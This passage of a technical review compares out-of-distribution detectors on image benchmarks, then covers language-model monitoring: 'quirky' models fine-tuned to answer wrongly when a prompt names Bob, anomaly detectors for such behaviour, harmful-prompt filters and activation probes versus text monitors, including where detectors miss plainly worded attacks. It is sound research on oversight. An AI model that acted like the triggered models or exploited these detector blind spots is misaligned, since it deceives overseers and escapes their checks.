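| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 90.64 (nearest neighbour) | 90.73 | 93.48 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 81.05 (highest logit) | 77.76 | 82.92 (relative Mahalanobis) |
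| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.34 | 83.69 (temperature scaling) | 90.13 | 93.90 (ASH) |
| ImageNet, all classes | 76.02 | 78.17 (ASH) | 85.23 | 95.74 (ASH) |

The softmax baseline trails the best detector by 0.35 to 2.61 points on near-OOD images and by 2.75 to 10.51 points on far-OOD images. These gaps overstate the advantage of the more complex detectors, because the best one was chosen using the test results. On the full ImageNet, 14 of the 18 other post-hoc detectors beat the baseline on far-OOD images, but only 6 did on near-OOD images.

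No detector was best on every benchmark. ASH, which removes most of a network's late activations and simplifies the rest, was the best on ImageNet but scored about 12 points below the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images but scored 5 points below the baseline on ImageNet's. The Mahalanobis detector that combines many layers, which later came first on OpenMIBOOD, scored 49.67% on ImageNet's near-OOD images, about the same as chance.

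Temperature scaling was the only post-hoc detector that beat the baseline on all eight groups, with gains of 0.06 to 2.33 points. It is also nearly the simplest, since it only divides the logits by a constant before computing the softmax.

Methods that change how the network is trained did well on small images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the best one trained without outliers reached 92.68% on near-OOD and 96.74% on far-OOD, ahead of every post-hoc detector. On the full ImageNet, the best results without outliers were 76.52% and 92.18%, both behind ASH. Yang and colleagues had also found in 2022 that extra training generally brought no advantage. The ImageNet comparison may understate how well these methods work, because Zhang and colleagues only fine-tuned an already trained network for 30 epochs where no official weights existed. They suggest that such methods may need larger models or longer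 training.

Improving the classifier's ordinary training helped more. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best result in the paper. It raised the softmax baseline's AUROC only from 76.02% to 77.49%, so a more elaborate score can give a larger advantage on a better network.

All these figures come from tests without altered ID images. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, redrawn and newly collected images of the ImageNet classes to the ID test set, most detectors lost more than 10 points on near-OOD, and the softmax baseline fell to 60.79%.

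### Outliers that show the training classes

The choice of outliers can reverse a ranking of detectors. In 2022, the benchmark's near-OOD group for ImageNet included plants from iNaturalist and photographs from OpenImage-O. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best post-hoc detector on that group, 11.5 points ahead of the softmax baseline. Version 1.5 of the benchmark moved both datasets to the far-OOD group and replaced them with SSB-hard and NINCO, on which nearest-neighbour distance trails the baseline. Code fixes may also have contributed to the reversal, but both versions used a ResNet-50.

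Many outlier datasets also contain images that are not outliers. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of eleven datasets used with ImageNet. An ImageNet class was visible in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% of those from Species and 41.6% of those from SSB-hard, but in only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. For example, Places has a hayfield category, although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and some images of striped textures show zebras, another ImageNet class.

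A detector that correctly accepts such an image loses points, which penalises better networks. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised oranges in the background and accepted the image. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector rejected the image and was scored as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from Species, the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance fell by 33.2 points and that of the softmax baseline by 25.6, so the errors had made the baseline's disadvantage look smaller than it was.

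Version 1.5 still uses SSB-hard for half of its near-OOD score on ImageNet. Suppose a detector ranked the true outliers in SSB-hard perfectly and treated the mislabelled 41.6% like ordinary ID images. Its AUROC would be

$$0.584 \times 1 + 0.416 \times 0.5 \approx 0.79$$

Yet *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports an AUROC of 92.7% for ViM on this dataset. The network was trained partly on the larger version of ImageNet that the images came from. If the sample is representative, ViM could reach that score only by also rating most of the mislabelled images as outliers.

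Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a clean replacement, with 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. Many detectors still did not consistently beat the softmax baseline across networks. Relative Mahalanobis distance and two scores based on cosine similarity came closest. The best pairing of score and network was ordinary Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, but on other networks that score often did worse than its alternatives. Even the best pairing accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble its bagels.

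### Plain black images

NINCO comes with 17 simple tests that use synthetic images, such as plain colours and noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the usual threshold. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance were among the best detectors on real photographs, but each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

With one ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the softmax baseline rejected them all. A broken or covered camera could easily produce such images. But in another test on the same network, the baseline accepted 60.5% of the images. Cosine similarity to the class means was more reliable, failing several tests on only 7 of the 26 networks. Müller and Hein later identified the length of the feature vector, which cosine similarity ignores, as a cause of missed black images.

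An average over many datasets would hide these failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately.

### One network design, 56 ways to train it

Most benchmarks test detectors on networks trained in a standard way. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different augmentations, objectives or training schedules. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, small pictures of digits and clothes, and NINCO's synthetic images.

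The kind of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The match between detector and network explained another 21%, far more than either one alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD images, on which all the detectors struggle, the match's share rose to 33%.

Several detectors, including ASH, SCALE and ReAct, performed best or nearly best on the standard network, probably because their developers had designed and tested them on it. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large activations. Newer training recipes that blend images together change the activations, so clipping that helped on the standard network may no longer help. These recipes also make the classifier more accurate, but average detection improved with accuracy only up to 76.2%, the standard network's accuracy, and then declined slightly.

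Despite specialising, SCALE still had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. GRAM, a detector from 2020 that looks for unusual relationships between activations in many layers, came second with 6.54 and varied less from network to network. Its high rank is probably due in large part to the digits, clothes and synthetic images. In version 1.5 of OpenOOD, which has none of these for ImageNet, GRAM scored 61.70% on near-OOD, far below the softmax baseline.

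The softmax baseline ranked low, and much of its weakness comes from ID images that the network misclassifies. It separated outliers from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.70%. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 89.13% and 83.96%. The baseline is better at finding the network's mistakes on ID images, with an AUROC of 84.75% compared with 63.15% for nearest-neighbour distance. A developer who wants to withhold every unreliable prediction, including mistakes on ID images, might therefore still prefer it.

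Krumpl and colleagues advise developers with a standard network to trust the methods that lead on established benchmarks. They advise those whose network had more elaborate training to use detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or to test on the network itself. Their detailed results cover only ResNet-50, though a preliminary check on vision transformers agreed with the main findings.

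### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Even a clean dataset such as NINCO takes its images from sources other than ImageNet, so a detector may respond to differences in image style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from September 2026, avoids this by taking its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set. When other researchers relabelled that set, they judged that 2,597 of its 50,000 images belonged to no ImageNet class. Annotators then confirmed that 655 of these show an identifiable object outside the thousand classes, such as a small tropical fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". The original labellers had accepted all 655, so these outliers are difficult for people too.

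The table shows FPR95 in percent for five of the eight networks tested. "Scaled" refers to Müller and Hein's remedy.

| Network | Softmax baseline | ASH | Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | Best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0 | 95.1 | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| ViT-B | 78.3 | 95.7 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5 | 87.2 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2 | 94.2 | 64.4 | 64.4 |

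The most successful approach was Mahalanobis distance, a formula from 2018, with small corrections. Some version of it was the best detector, or within 2.3 points of the best, on all eight networks. The softmax baseline trailed the best detector by 4.7 to 15.8 points. ASH, the winner on ImageNet in version 1.5, was close to random guessing on most of the newer networks.

No combination accepted fewer than 64.4% of the outliers. With only 655 images, any of these figures could be off by almost 4 points, which is much too little to change the conclusion. On NINCO, by comparison, the best detector accepted 16.9% with EVA02-L.

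Information about the outliers helped much more than a better score. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also tests networks that compare images with text, using a method called NegLabel. Let $h$ be the image's vector, $t_c$ the vectors for the names of the ID classes, and $n_m$ the vectors for a list of possible outliers, all of length 1. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the ID names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{h^\top t_c/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{h^\top t_c/\tau} + \sum_m e^{h^\top n_m/\tau}}$$

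The constant $\tau$ is 0.01, so the closest names dominate the sums. With the SigLIP2 network, the best score that used no list of outlier names accepted 71.8% of the outliers. Adding about 19,600 names that a language model had proposed as close relatives of the ID classes lowered this to 51.3%, and with the outliers' true names it was 6.0%. A developer would not know the true names, but this result shows that the network's features contained most of the information needed to recognise the outliers.

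The list has to suit the test, as training outliers do. On thirteen other datasets, the close relatives gave an average FPR95 of 58.3%, worse than the 47.2% for dictionary words chosen to be unlike the ID classes.

### Combining detectors and choosing between them

Combining detectors should help if they catch different outliers. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) studied 28 scores and found that some were redundant while others captured complementary information. They tried four ways to combine them, from a majority vote to a method based on optimal transport, and report that combining scores significantly improved on the best existing results.

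One of their methods needs only a count. For an input with scores $y_1, \dots, y_d$, it computes the share of $n$ ID examples whose scores are no higher on any detector:

$$\hat F(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(s_1(x_i) \le y_1, \dots, s_d(x_i) \le y_d\big)$$

A high share suggests an outlier. An input with an extreme score from one detector but an average score from another gets a share of at most about one half, so the method gives higher shares to inputs that all the detectors score as unusual. Fitting it requires no outliers, but someone still has to choose which detectors to include. Novello and colleagues suggest choosing them with known outliers or, if there are none, with a substitute set like those used in outlier exposure.

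In *SABRE* (August 2026), Wisell and Sekeh tested nine detectors with CLIP on everyday photographs and colon tissue, and showed why the choice of detector matters for each deployment. A version of the softmax baseline that compares images with class names had an AUROC of 97.7% on iNaturalist but 31.2% on one tissue dataset, where it usually rated outliers as more normal than in-distribution images. Mahalanobis distance fell only from 93.1% to 79.6%.

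SABRE uses three language-model agents to choose up to three detectors for each image and combine their scores. A small labelled sample of ID images and outliers from the deployment determines how much each detector counts. If a detector's AUROC on this sample is $A$, its weight is

$$w = \max(0,\, 2A - 1)$$

so a detector at or below chance has no influence. The table gives AUROC in percent on held-out images from the same tissue dataset:

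| Method | AUROC | Detectors run per image |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, equal weights | 68.6 | 9.0 |
| All nine, weighted by the sample | 78.7 | 9.0 |
| SABRE | 76.3 | 2.6 |
| Random choice, same weights | 76.6 | 2.3 |
| Best single detector | 79.9 | 1.0 |

The improvement comes from the labelled sample, because choosing detectors at random worked as well as using the agents. The sample already ranks the detectors, so a developer could use the top one, even though Wisell and Sekeh note that a deployed system cannot know the best single detector in advance. SABRE reached 78.1% with fifty labelled images, and larger samples did no better. A developer could also train a feature classifier on the same images. That would be the natural comparison, but the study did not include it.

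### Why the feature classifier is missing

None of these benchmarks tests a logistic regression trained on ImageNet features and example outliers, so they cannot show how the method recommended by Cao and colleagues would rank. The benchmarks omit it partly because of their scope. Krumpl and colleagues consider only post-hoc detectors that need no outlier samples, arguing that nobody knows the outliers before deployment. Zhang and colleagues allow methods that train on outliers but provide no training outliers for the full ImageNet. They say that images that do not overlap with the test outliers are hard to find, and that no method trained on outliers had succeeded at that scale.

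Version 1.5 supplies training outliers for CIFAR and the 200-class version of ImageNet, so the rules would permit a feature classifier on both. All four methods that use these outliers retrain the network instead. The organisers gave priority to methods with public code from leading conferences and journals, which may explain why a plain logistic regression is absent.

The ban on outliers is also only partial. Both benchmarks tune detectors' settings on validation sets that include outliers. For ImageNet, version 1.5 reserves 1,763 photographs from OpenImage-O for this purpose. A logistic regression could be trained on the same photographs. It would have an unfair advantage on the rest of OpenImage-O, which is one of the five test datasets, but the other four would provide a reasonable test.

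The method in OpenOOD most similar to a feature classifier is OpenGAN, which trains a network to tell real ID features from artificial ones and uses that network as the detector. With CIFAR-10, it scored about 54% on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and its far-OOD result varied widely between training runs. This is weak evidence about the feature classifier because that classifier learns from real outliers.

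Outlier exposure better shows what real outliers can add under these rules. On CIFAR-100, it reached 88.30% on near-OOD images, more than 7 points above every post-hoc detector. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the two test datasets. On the 200-class ImageNet, it led the softmax baseline by 1.5 points on near-OOD images. On far-OOD images, it trailed the baseline by 1.1 points and ASH by almost 5.

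## Language models and detectors fitted only to normal inputs

Image benchmarks often leave out training outliers because nobody knows in advance what a deployed system will encounter. With language models, people may also fail to recognise bad behaviour when they see it. If a model learns to flatter its supervisors or repeat their mistakes, they will tend to rate its answers as good, and they cannot train a classifier on bad examples they have not identified.

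Developers can still collect inputs where they trust the model, such as easy questions whose answers they have checked. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, fits a detector to the model's internal activity on these inputs alone. The detector then flags any input that produces unusual activity, so that developers can discard or investigate the answer. They don't have to guess what might trigger the bad behaviour, whereas methods that search for hidden backdoors usually assume the trigger is a rare word or pattern in the input.

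For language models, activations take the place of image features. The model splits text into tokens, and each layer computes a vector of activations for every token. Mistral 7B, for example, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A detector can use the last token's vector, which depends on the whole prompt, or an average over all tokens, as Barkley and colleagues did with Qwen3 on CLINC150.

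### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

The usual test comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the mistake is to call a sum correct only if its first digit is one too high.

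They trained a probe at each layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of all the probes on those questions, and measured Mahalanobis distance from it. This detector, which used no examples of Bob, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

A detector might do well on this test by noticing that the name Alice is missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose made that harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) by giving each character 16 names. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and reported results for ten tasks. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names.

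Even Alice's test questions therefore differ from the trusted ones, but a good detector must still accept them. Adding the names either lowered the accuracy of Mahalanobis distance on Mistral or left it unchanged on every task except modular addition. The earlier score of 0.95 may therefore be partly due to the names.

### From one Gaussian to normalizing flows

The simplest detector applies the label-free Mahalanobis distance to the activations at each layer, with the trusted set as ID data. Local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares how densely trusted examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours:

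$$\text{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ trusted examples nearest to $x$, and $\rho_k$ is a local density, roughly one divided by the average distance to the $k$ nearest examples. A score near 1 is normal, and a score of 2 means trusted examples are about twice as dense around the neighbours as around the input. LOF can handle trusted data that form both tight and loose clusters, which a single covariance describes badly.

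Two other approaches first convert the activations with a second network, which someone has to train:

- **Sparse autoencoder:** This network rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One score simply counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set.
- **Normalizing flow:** This network, which also appeared among the medical detectors, gives a probability density for each input. The detector can use that density or apply Mahalanobis distance to the converted activations.

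Johnston and colleagues also tried a detector based on attribution, which estimates how much each attention head affects the model's choice between "yes" and "no". Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Attribution describes how the model reached its answer, so it is closer to the original idea of a "mechanistic" anomaly.

The table shows AUROC on Llama, the only model they tested autoencoders and flows on. Each score combines multiple layers where available.

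| Detector | All ten tasks | Five arithmetic tasks | Population | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.491 | 0.541 |
| LOF | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.581 | 0.488 |
| Autoencoder, count of new features | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.481 | 0.454 |
| Flow, Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.475 | 0.553 |
| Flow, probability density | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.472 | 0.565 |
| Attribution, LOF | 0.730 | 0.932 | 0.479 | 0.659 |

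The extra networks did not improve detection enough to justify training them. Mahalanobis distance, the autoencoder and the better of the two flow scores were all almost perfect on arithmetic and close to chance on the other tasks. Across tasks and layers, the results of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of LOF and 0.99 with those of the autoencoder.

LOF's small lead in the first column comes from three of the ten tasks (science questions, hemispheres and logical inference) on which Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their published averages match the individual results only if all ten tasks are included. On the other seven tasks, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857, the flow with Mahalanobis distance 0.856, the autoencoder 0.846 and LOF 0.843.

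### What mattered more than the score

The choice of language model made a larger difference. On questions about city populations, LOF scored 0.987 with Mistral and 0.581 with Llama, although both models had learned Bob's behaviour. Llama is the more capable model, but Johnston and colleagues leave open whether detection gets harder as models improve, since two small models cannot show a trend.

Attribution helped on one task, logical inference with Mistral, where LOF scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions. Across the nine tasks with scores for both, however, LOF averaged slightly lower on attributions (0.837) than on activations (0.846). Its overall attribution average is higher, at 0.850, because it also includes squaring, an easy task that the activation average leaves out. A simple combination of the two kinds of feature did not improve detection.

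The detectors' results depended heavily on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the two means by the total variance. No detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Results on the crystal benchmark depended on the features in the same way.

Unlabelled test data helped more than any of the extra networks. A method called quantum entropy rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data do. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best detectors fitted only to trusted data. On Mistral's sentiment task it reached 0.975, while LOF reached 0.658.

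But quantum entropy needs a batch that already contains Bob's questions, so a developer could use it to find misbehaviour in past traffic but not to stop the first instance.

Johnston and colleagues also tested a probe trained on common misconceptions and correct statements, so the errors it learned from were of a different kind. On the six tasks with a combined result for this probe, it averaged 0.642, while LOF averaged 0.770 without any bad examples. The probe did well on populations (0.912) but worse than chance on addition (0.408).

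### A comparison in a retrieval system

A retrieval system searches a knowledge base and gives the results to a language model, which writes the answer. If the knowledge base does not cover a question, the model may still write a fluent reply. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested lightweight detectors for such questions on 16 subjects, including COVID-19 vaccines, the topic of a chatbot that users of the forum 4chan had attacked.

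They turn each query into a vector of 768 numbers and project it onto a few principal components of the knowledge base. Three detectors then draw a small region around the query, which is a ball, a cube or a box with unequal sides. The labelled training queries inside the region vote on whether the new query is ID. If the region is empty, the detector rejects the query.

In one experiment, these regions appear to be much more accurate than trained classifiers. The table shows accuracy on the 4chan queries for two choices of training outliers, using the highest-variance components.

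| Training outliers | Ball | Cube | Box | Logistic regression | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks written by a language model | 0.889 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.753 | 0.796 |
| Queries about other subjects | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.600 | 0.722 | 0.741 |

The scores of 0.996 are almost no evidence of the regions' quality, because every query in that test counted as an outlier and a detector that rejected everything would score 1. The cube and the box used four components and a tiny radius, and only 0.7% of the regions contained any training query, so the detectors rejected nearly everything by default. With the other training outliers, between 70% and 88% of the regions contained training queries, and the classifiers did better than the detectors.

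A balanced test gives a better idea of how well the methods work. On 150 reworded COVID-19 questions and 150 queries from 4chan, the three regions, logistic regression, the SVM and a Gaussian mixture model were 53% to 61% accurate. GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same queries, was 72% accurate but took about three seconds per query, whereas the small detectors took microseconds. Some of the 4chan queries were probably answerable, which would lower every score.

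The regions take votes from labelled outliers, so the experiment also doesn't compare a classifier with a normal-only detector. The study does include normal-only baselines. When the training and test outliers both came from other subjects, nearest-neighbour distance averaged 95.2% accuracy over the 16 subjects and Mahalanobis distance averaged 93.0%. Logistic regression reached 95.1% and the SVM up to 95.4%, so training on example outliers improved accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points over nearest-neighbour distance.

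Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then labelled 201 of the 4chan queries by hand and tested classifiers trained on the generated attacks. Mahalanobis distance was 76.1% accurate, compared with 57% to 61% for logistic regression and the SVM. Three other detectors all scored exactly 76.6%, which is the accuracy of rejecting every query if 154 of the 201 were outliers. Mahalanobis distance may have done little more than reject every query, so its higher score may not mean that the classifiers had overfitted to the generated attacks.

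### Treating unsafe prompts as untypical ones

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to harmful requests. They train their detector, T3, only on safe prompts, and it flags any prompt that differs enough from them. They argue that a filter trained on known attacks will always lag behind new ones.

T3 works in three steps:

1. Convert each prompt into three vectors with three different text encoders, and scale each vector to length 1.
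2. For each encoder, compute four statistics that describe how the prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of a reference set of safe prompts.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around a single class, to the resulting twelve numbers for safe prompts. Flag prompts that fit poorly.

To define the statistics, let $B(z; Z)$ be the ball around $z$ that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in a set $Z$. Let $X$ be the $m$ safe reference prompts and $Y$ the batch of prompts under test. For a test prompt $y$:

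$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big(y \in B(x_i; X)\big), \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big(x_i \in B(y; Y)\big)$$

Density is the number of safe prompts whose neighbourhood contains $y$, and recall is the number of safe prompts in the neighbourhood of $y$. The other two statistics, precision and coverage, indicate whether density and recall, respectively, are above zero.

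T3 was much better than simple distances on the same kind of data. The table shows AUROC on six sets of harmful prompts:

| Harmful prompts | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | T3, mixture | T3, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (tweets) | 0.726 | 0.803 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Davidson (tweets) | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.425 | 0.968 | 0.958 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.862 |
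| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0.450 | 0.679 | 0.580 |

Part of this advantage arises because recall and coverage use the rest of the test batch, which the simple scores did not have. If a batch contains many similar harmful prompts, they lie close together, so their neighbourhoods are small and few safe prompts fall inside them. A single attack among ordinary requests would not have this effect.

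Ganguly and colleagues measured how much these two statistics contribute on four benchmarks. FPR95 was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four statistics, and between 21% and 35% with only density and precision, which need no batch. AUROC without the batch was still between 0.949 and 0.967, so the neighbourhood statistics also work on single prompts, but far less well at a strict threshold.

(The paper describes FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. Its figures fit the usual definition instead. On the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, for example, T3's 22.17% is exactly 133 of the 600 harmful prompts and matches no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The impressive percentages are therefore missed attacks and not false alarms.)

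The simple baselines may also do better with a different reference set. In a separate demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944, higher than it reached in any of the benchmark results. According to the appendix, a quarter of the benchmark's reference data comes from Anthropic's hh-rlhf conversations, and Ganguly and colleagues say that the "safe" half of that dataset contains extensive profanity. A detector fitted to such data would treat some toxic text as normal.

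A larger encoder did not help T3. With embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter model, T3's FPR95 on OffensEval was 28% to 40%, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% in the main experiment.

### A guarantee about false rejections

A company may want its order-tracking assistant to refuse medical questions, even harmless ones. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for this purpose that limits how often it rejects legitimate requests.

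SCOPE is a feature classifier with a normal-only threshold. It fits a logistic regression at each layer of a frozen language model, keeps the layer that works best on held-out examples, then sets the threshold with a fresh sample of $M$ ID requests. If the threshold is the $1-\varepsilon$ quantile of their scores, with the small correction that conformal prediction prescribes, then

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{ID}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

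The limit holds because a new ID request is equally likely to take any rank among the $M+1$ scores. With 999 calibration requests and $\varepsilon$ set to 5%, the limit is 5.1%. It applies to the average over samples, and only if future ID requests come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. It does not indicate how many outliers the detector will catch. The limit applies to any fixed score, so a developer could calibrate Mahalanobis distance in the same way.

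SCOPE adds a test for a stream of requests. The test uses the limit above, $\bar\varepsilon$, and a higher rejection rate, $p_1$, chosen in advance. A running total starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by $p_1/\bar\varepsilon$, and each acceptance multiplies it by $(1-p_1)/(1-\bar\varepsilon)$. If the true rejection rate never exceeds $\bar\varepsilon$, the probability that the total ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often someone checks. With $\bar\varepsilon$ at 5%, $p_1$ at 50% and $\alpha$ at 5%, a rejection multiplies the total by 10, an acceptance roughly halves it, and the test raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. The test can show that the traffic as a whole has changed, but not which requests are outliers.

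The table shows AUROC with Llama 2 7B as the frozen model:

| ID data | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis distance | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.636 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.799 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| CLINC150, banking | 0.890 | 0.799 | 1.000 |
| CLINC150, travel | 0.912 | 0.861 | 1.000 |
| Banking77, half of the request types | 0.468 | 0.671 | 0.958 |

In the first two rows, the training and test outliers came from different datasets, and Mahalanobis distance did as well as the classifier. SCOPE won by a large margin in the last three rows, where the outliers are requests similar to the ID data. The training and test outliers in those rows seem to share a source, which favours a trained classifier. SCOPE also selects its layer, while Li and colleagues ran the standard detectors on the final layer, so the outliers do not explain the whole gap.

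### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

All these detectors measure how much an input differs from a reference set, so they can flag a harmless request that is unusual and miss a dangerous one phrased in an ordinary way.

In the table for T3, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.272 on AdvBench, so it usually rated harmful requests as more typical than safe ones. AdvBench consists of short, plainly worded commands that look much like the instructions in the reference set. The opposite happened on modular addition, where LOF separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.999 even though Mistral had not properly learned Bob's behaviour. The detector was probably responding to the names in the prompt, since the model's answers had hardly changed.

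The quirky models also show that detectors flag correct answers as well as wrong ones. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the same answer as Alice. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the two agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed. An alarm is defensible when they agree, because the model may have reached a correct answer by a bad method, but someone investigating the alarms would find many correct answers.

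T3's best results have a similar weakness, because its safe test prompts came from collections of instructions for assistants, while the harmful ones usually came from another dataset. OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector could separate it from the safe prompts by recognising tweets. No test included polite tweets, or harmless questions from the workplace and programming benchmarks on which T3 scored above 0.99. Medical detectors use the same kind of shortcut when they recognise a different scanner.

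OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe prompts sound dangerous and come from the same benchmark as its harmful ones. After Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of these safe prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.911 with the mixture and 0.934 with the one-class SVM, compared with 0.790 for the best of the simpler normal-only detectors. T3 can therefore recognise some harmful requests without relying on differences in source, provided that developers can supply safe prompts of the same kind.

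Ganguly and colleagues answer the objection with two further experiments. In the first, they used the preferred responses in hh-rlhf as safe data and the rejected ones as outliers, and every method they tried performed close to chance. They attribute this to the reference data, because the two kinds of response often differ by only a few words and both contain offensive language. In the second, they tested 46 attacks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions. With 1,250 ordinary prompts as the reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed two of the 46 attacks at the usual threshold.

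They conclude that the method works if the reference set represents safe use. This condition is reasonable, but it means someone has to decide which prompts are safe and remove the rest, which is some of the work a normal-only detector was supposed to avoid. The second experiment also lacked a control set of genuine students' questions in the same style, so T3 may have detected the unusual phrasing rather than the harmful intent.

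Ganguly and colleagues add that classifiers trained on harmful examples also fail when the data change, and that every safety method is limited by its training distribution. They suggest using T3 as a first filter and passing borderline prompts to a system that can reason about intent. Johnston and colleagues are more cautious about their own detectors, which they consider possibly useful where the stakes are low. They say high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests closer to the intended task.

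Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues avoid the objection by using their detector only to determine whether the knowledge base can answer a question. They treat whether the system should answer it as a separate matter. For example, a question about hiding drug use may be within the scope of a chatbot on substance use, so rejecting it requires a separate policy filter. Such filters often include probes trained on labelled harmful examples.

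## Language models and activation classifiers against larger safety monitors

A probe that filters harmful requests detects a property people have labelled, whereas an OOD detector flags inputs unlike its training data. Harmful requests can look ordinary, so a probe's accuracy is not direct evidence of how well a classifier detects novelty.

Probes are still relevant to the 2020 recommendation because a linear probe is a feature classifier on a language model's activations, with harmful examples in place of outliers. A text monitor, which takes more compute, is a second language model that reads the conversation and classifies it. Researchers have compared the two on data from new sources, so their results show how well a small classifier on learned features generalises and what the larger system adds.

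A text monitor processes the whole conversation again, but a probe reuses activations that the deployed model has already computed. In Llama 3.3 70B, each layer has 8,192 activations per token, and a typical probe needs about 16,000 operations to combine them. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many. A probe requires access to the activations, which a company that rents another developer's model usually lacks.

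### High-stakes conversations

Those estimates come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). Its probes flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The team generated about 8,000 training examples with GPT-4o. To discourage the probes from learning individual words, they asked for matched pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, varied the language, tone and length, and removed examples that a word-count classifier could identify from a few words.

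The test data came from six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and requests to use software tools. GPT-4o labelled these too, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. McKenzie and colleagues discarded the ambiguous cases, which probably made the test easier than classifying real traffic.

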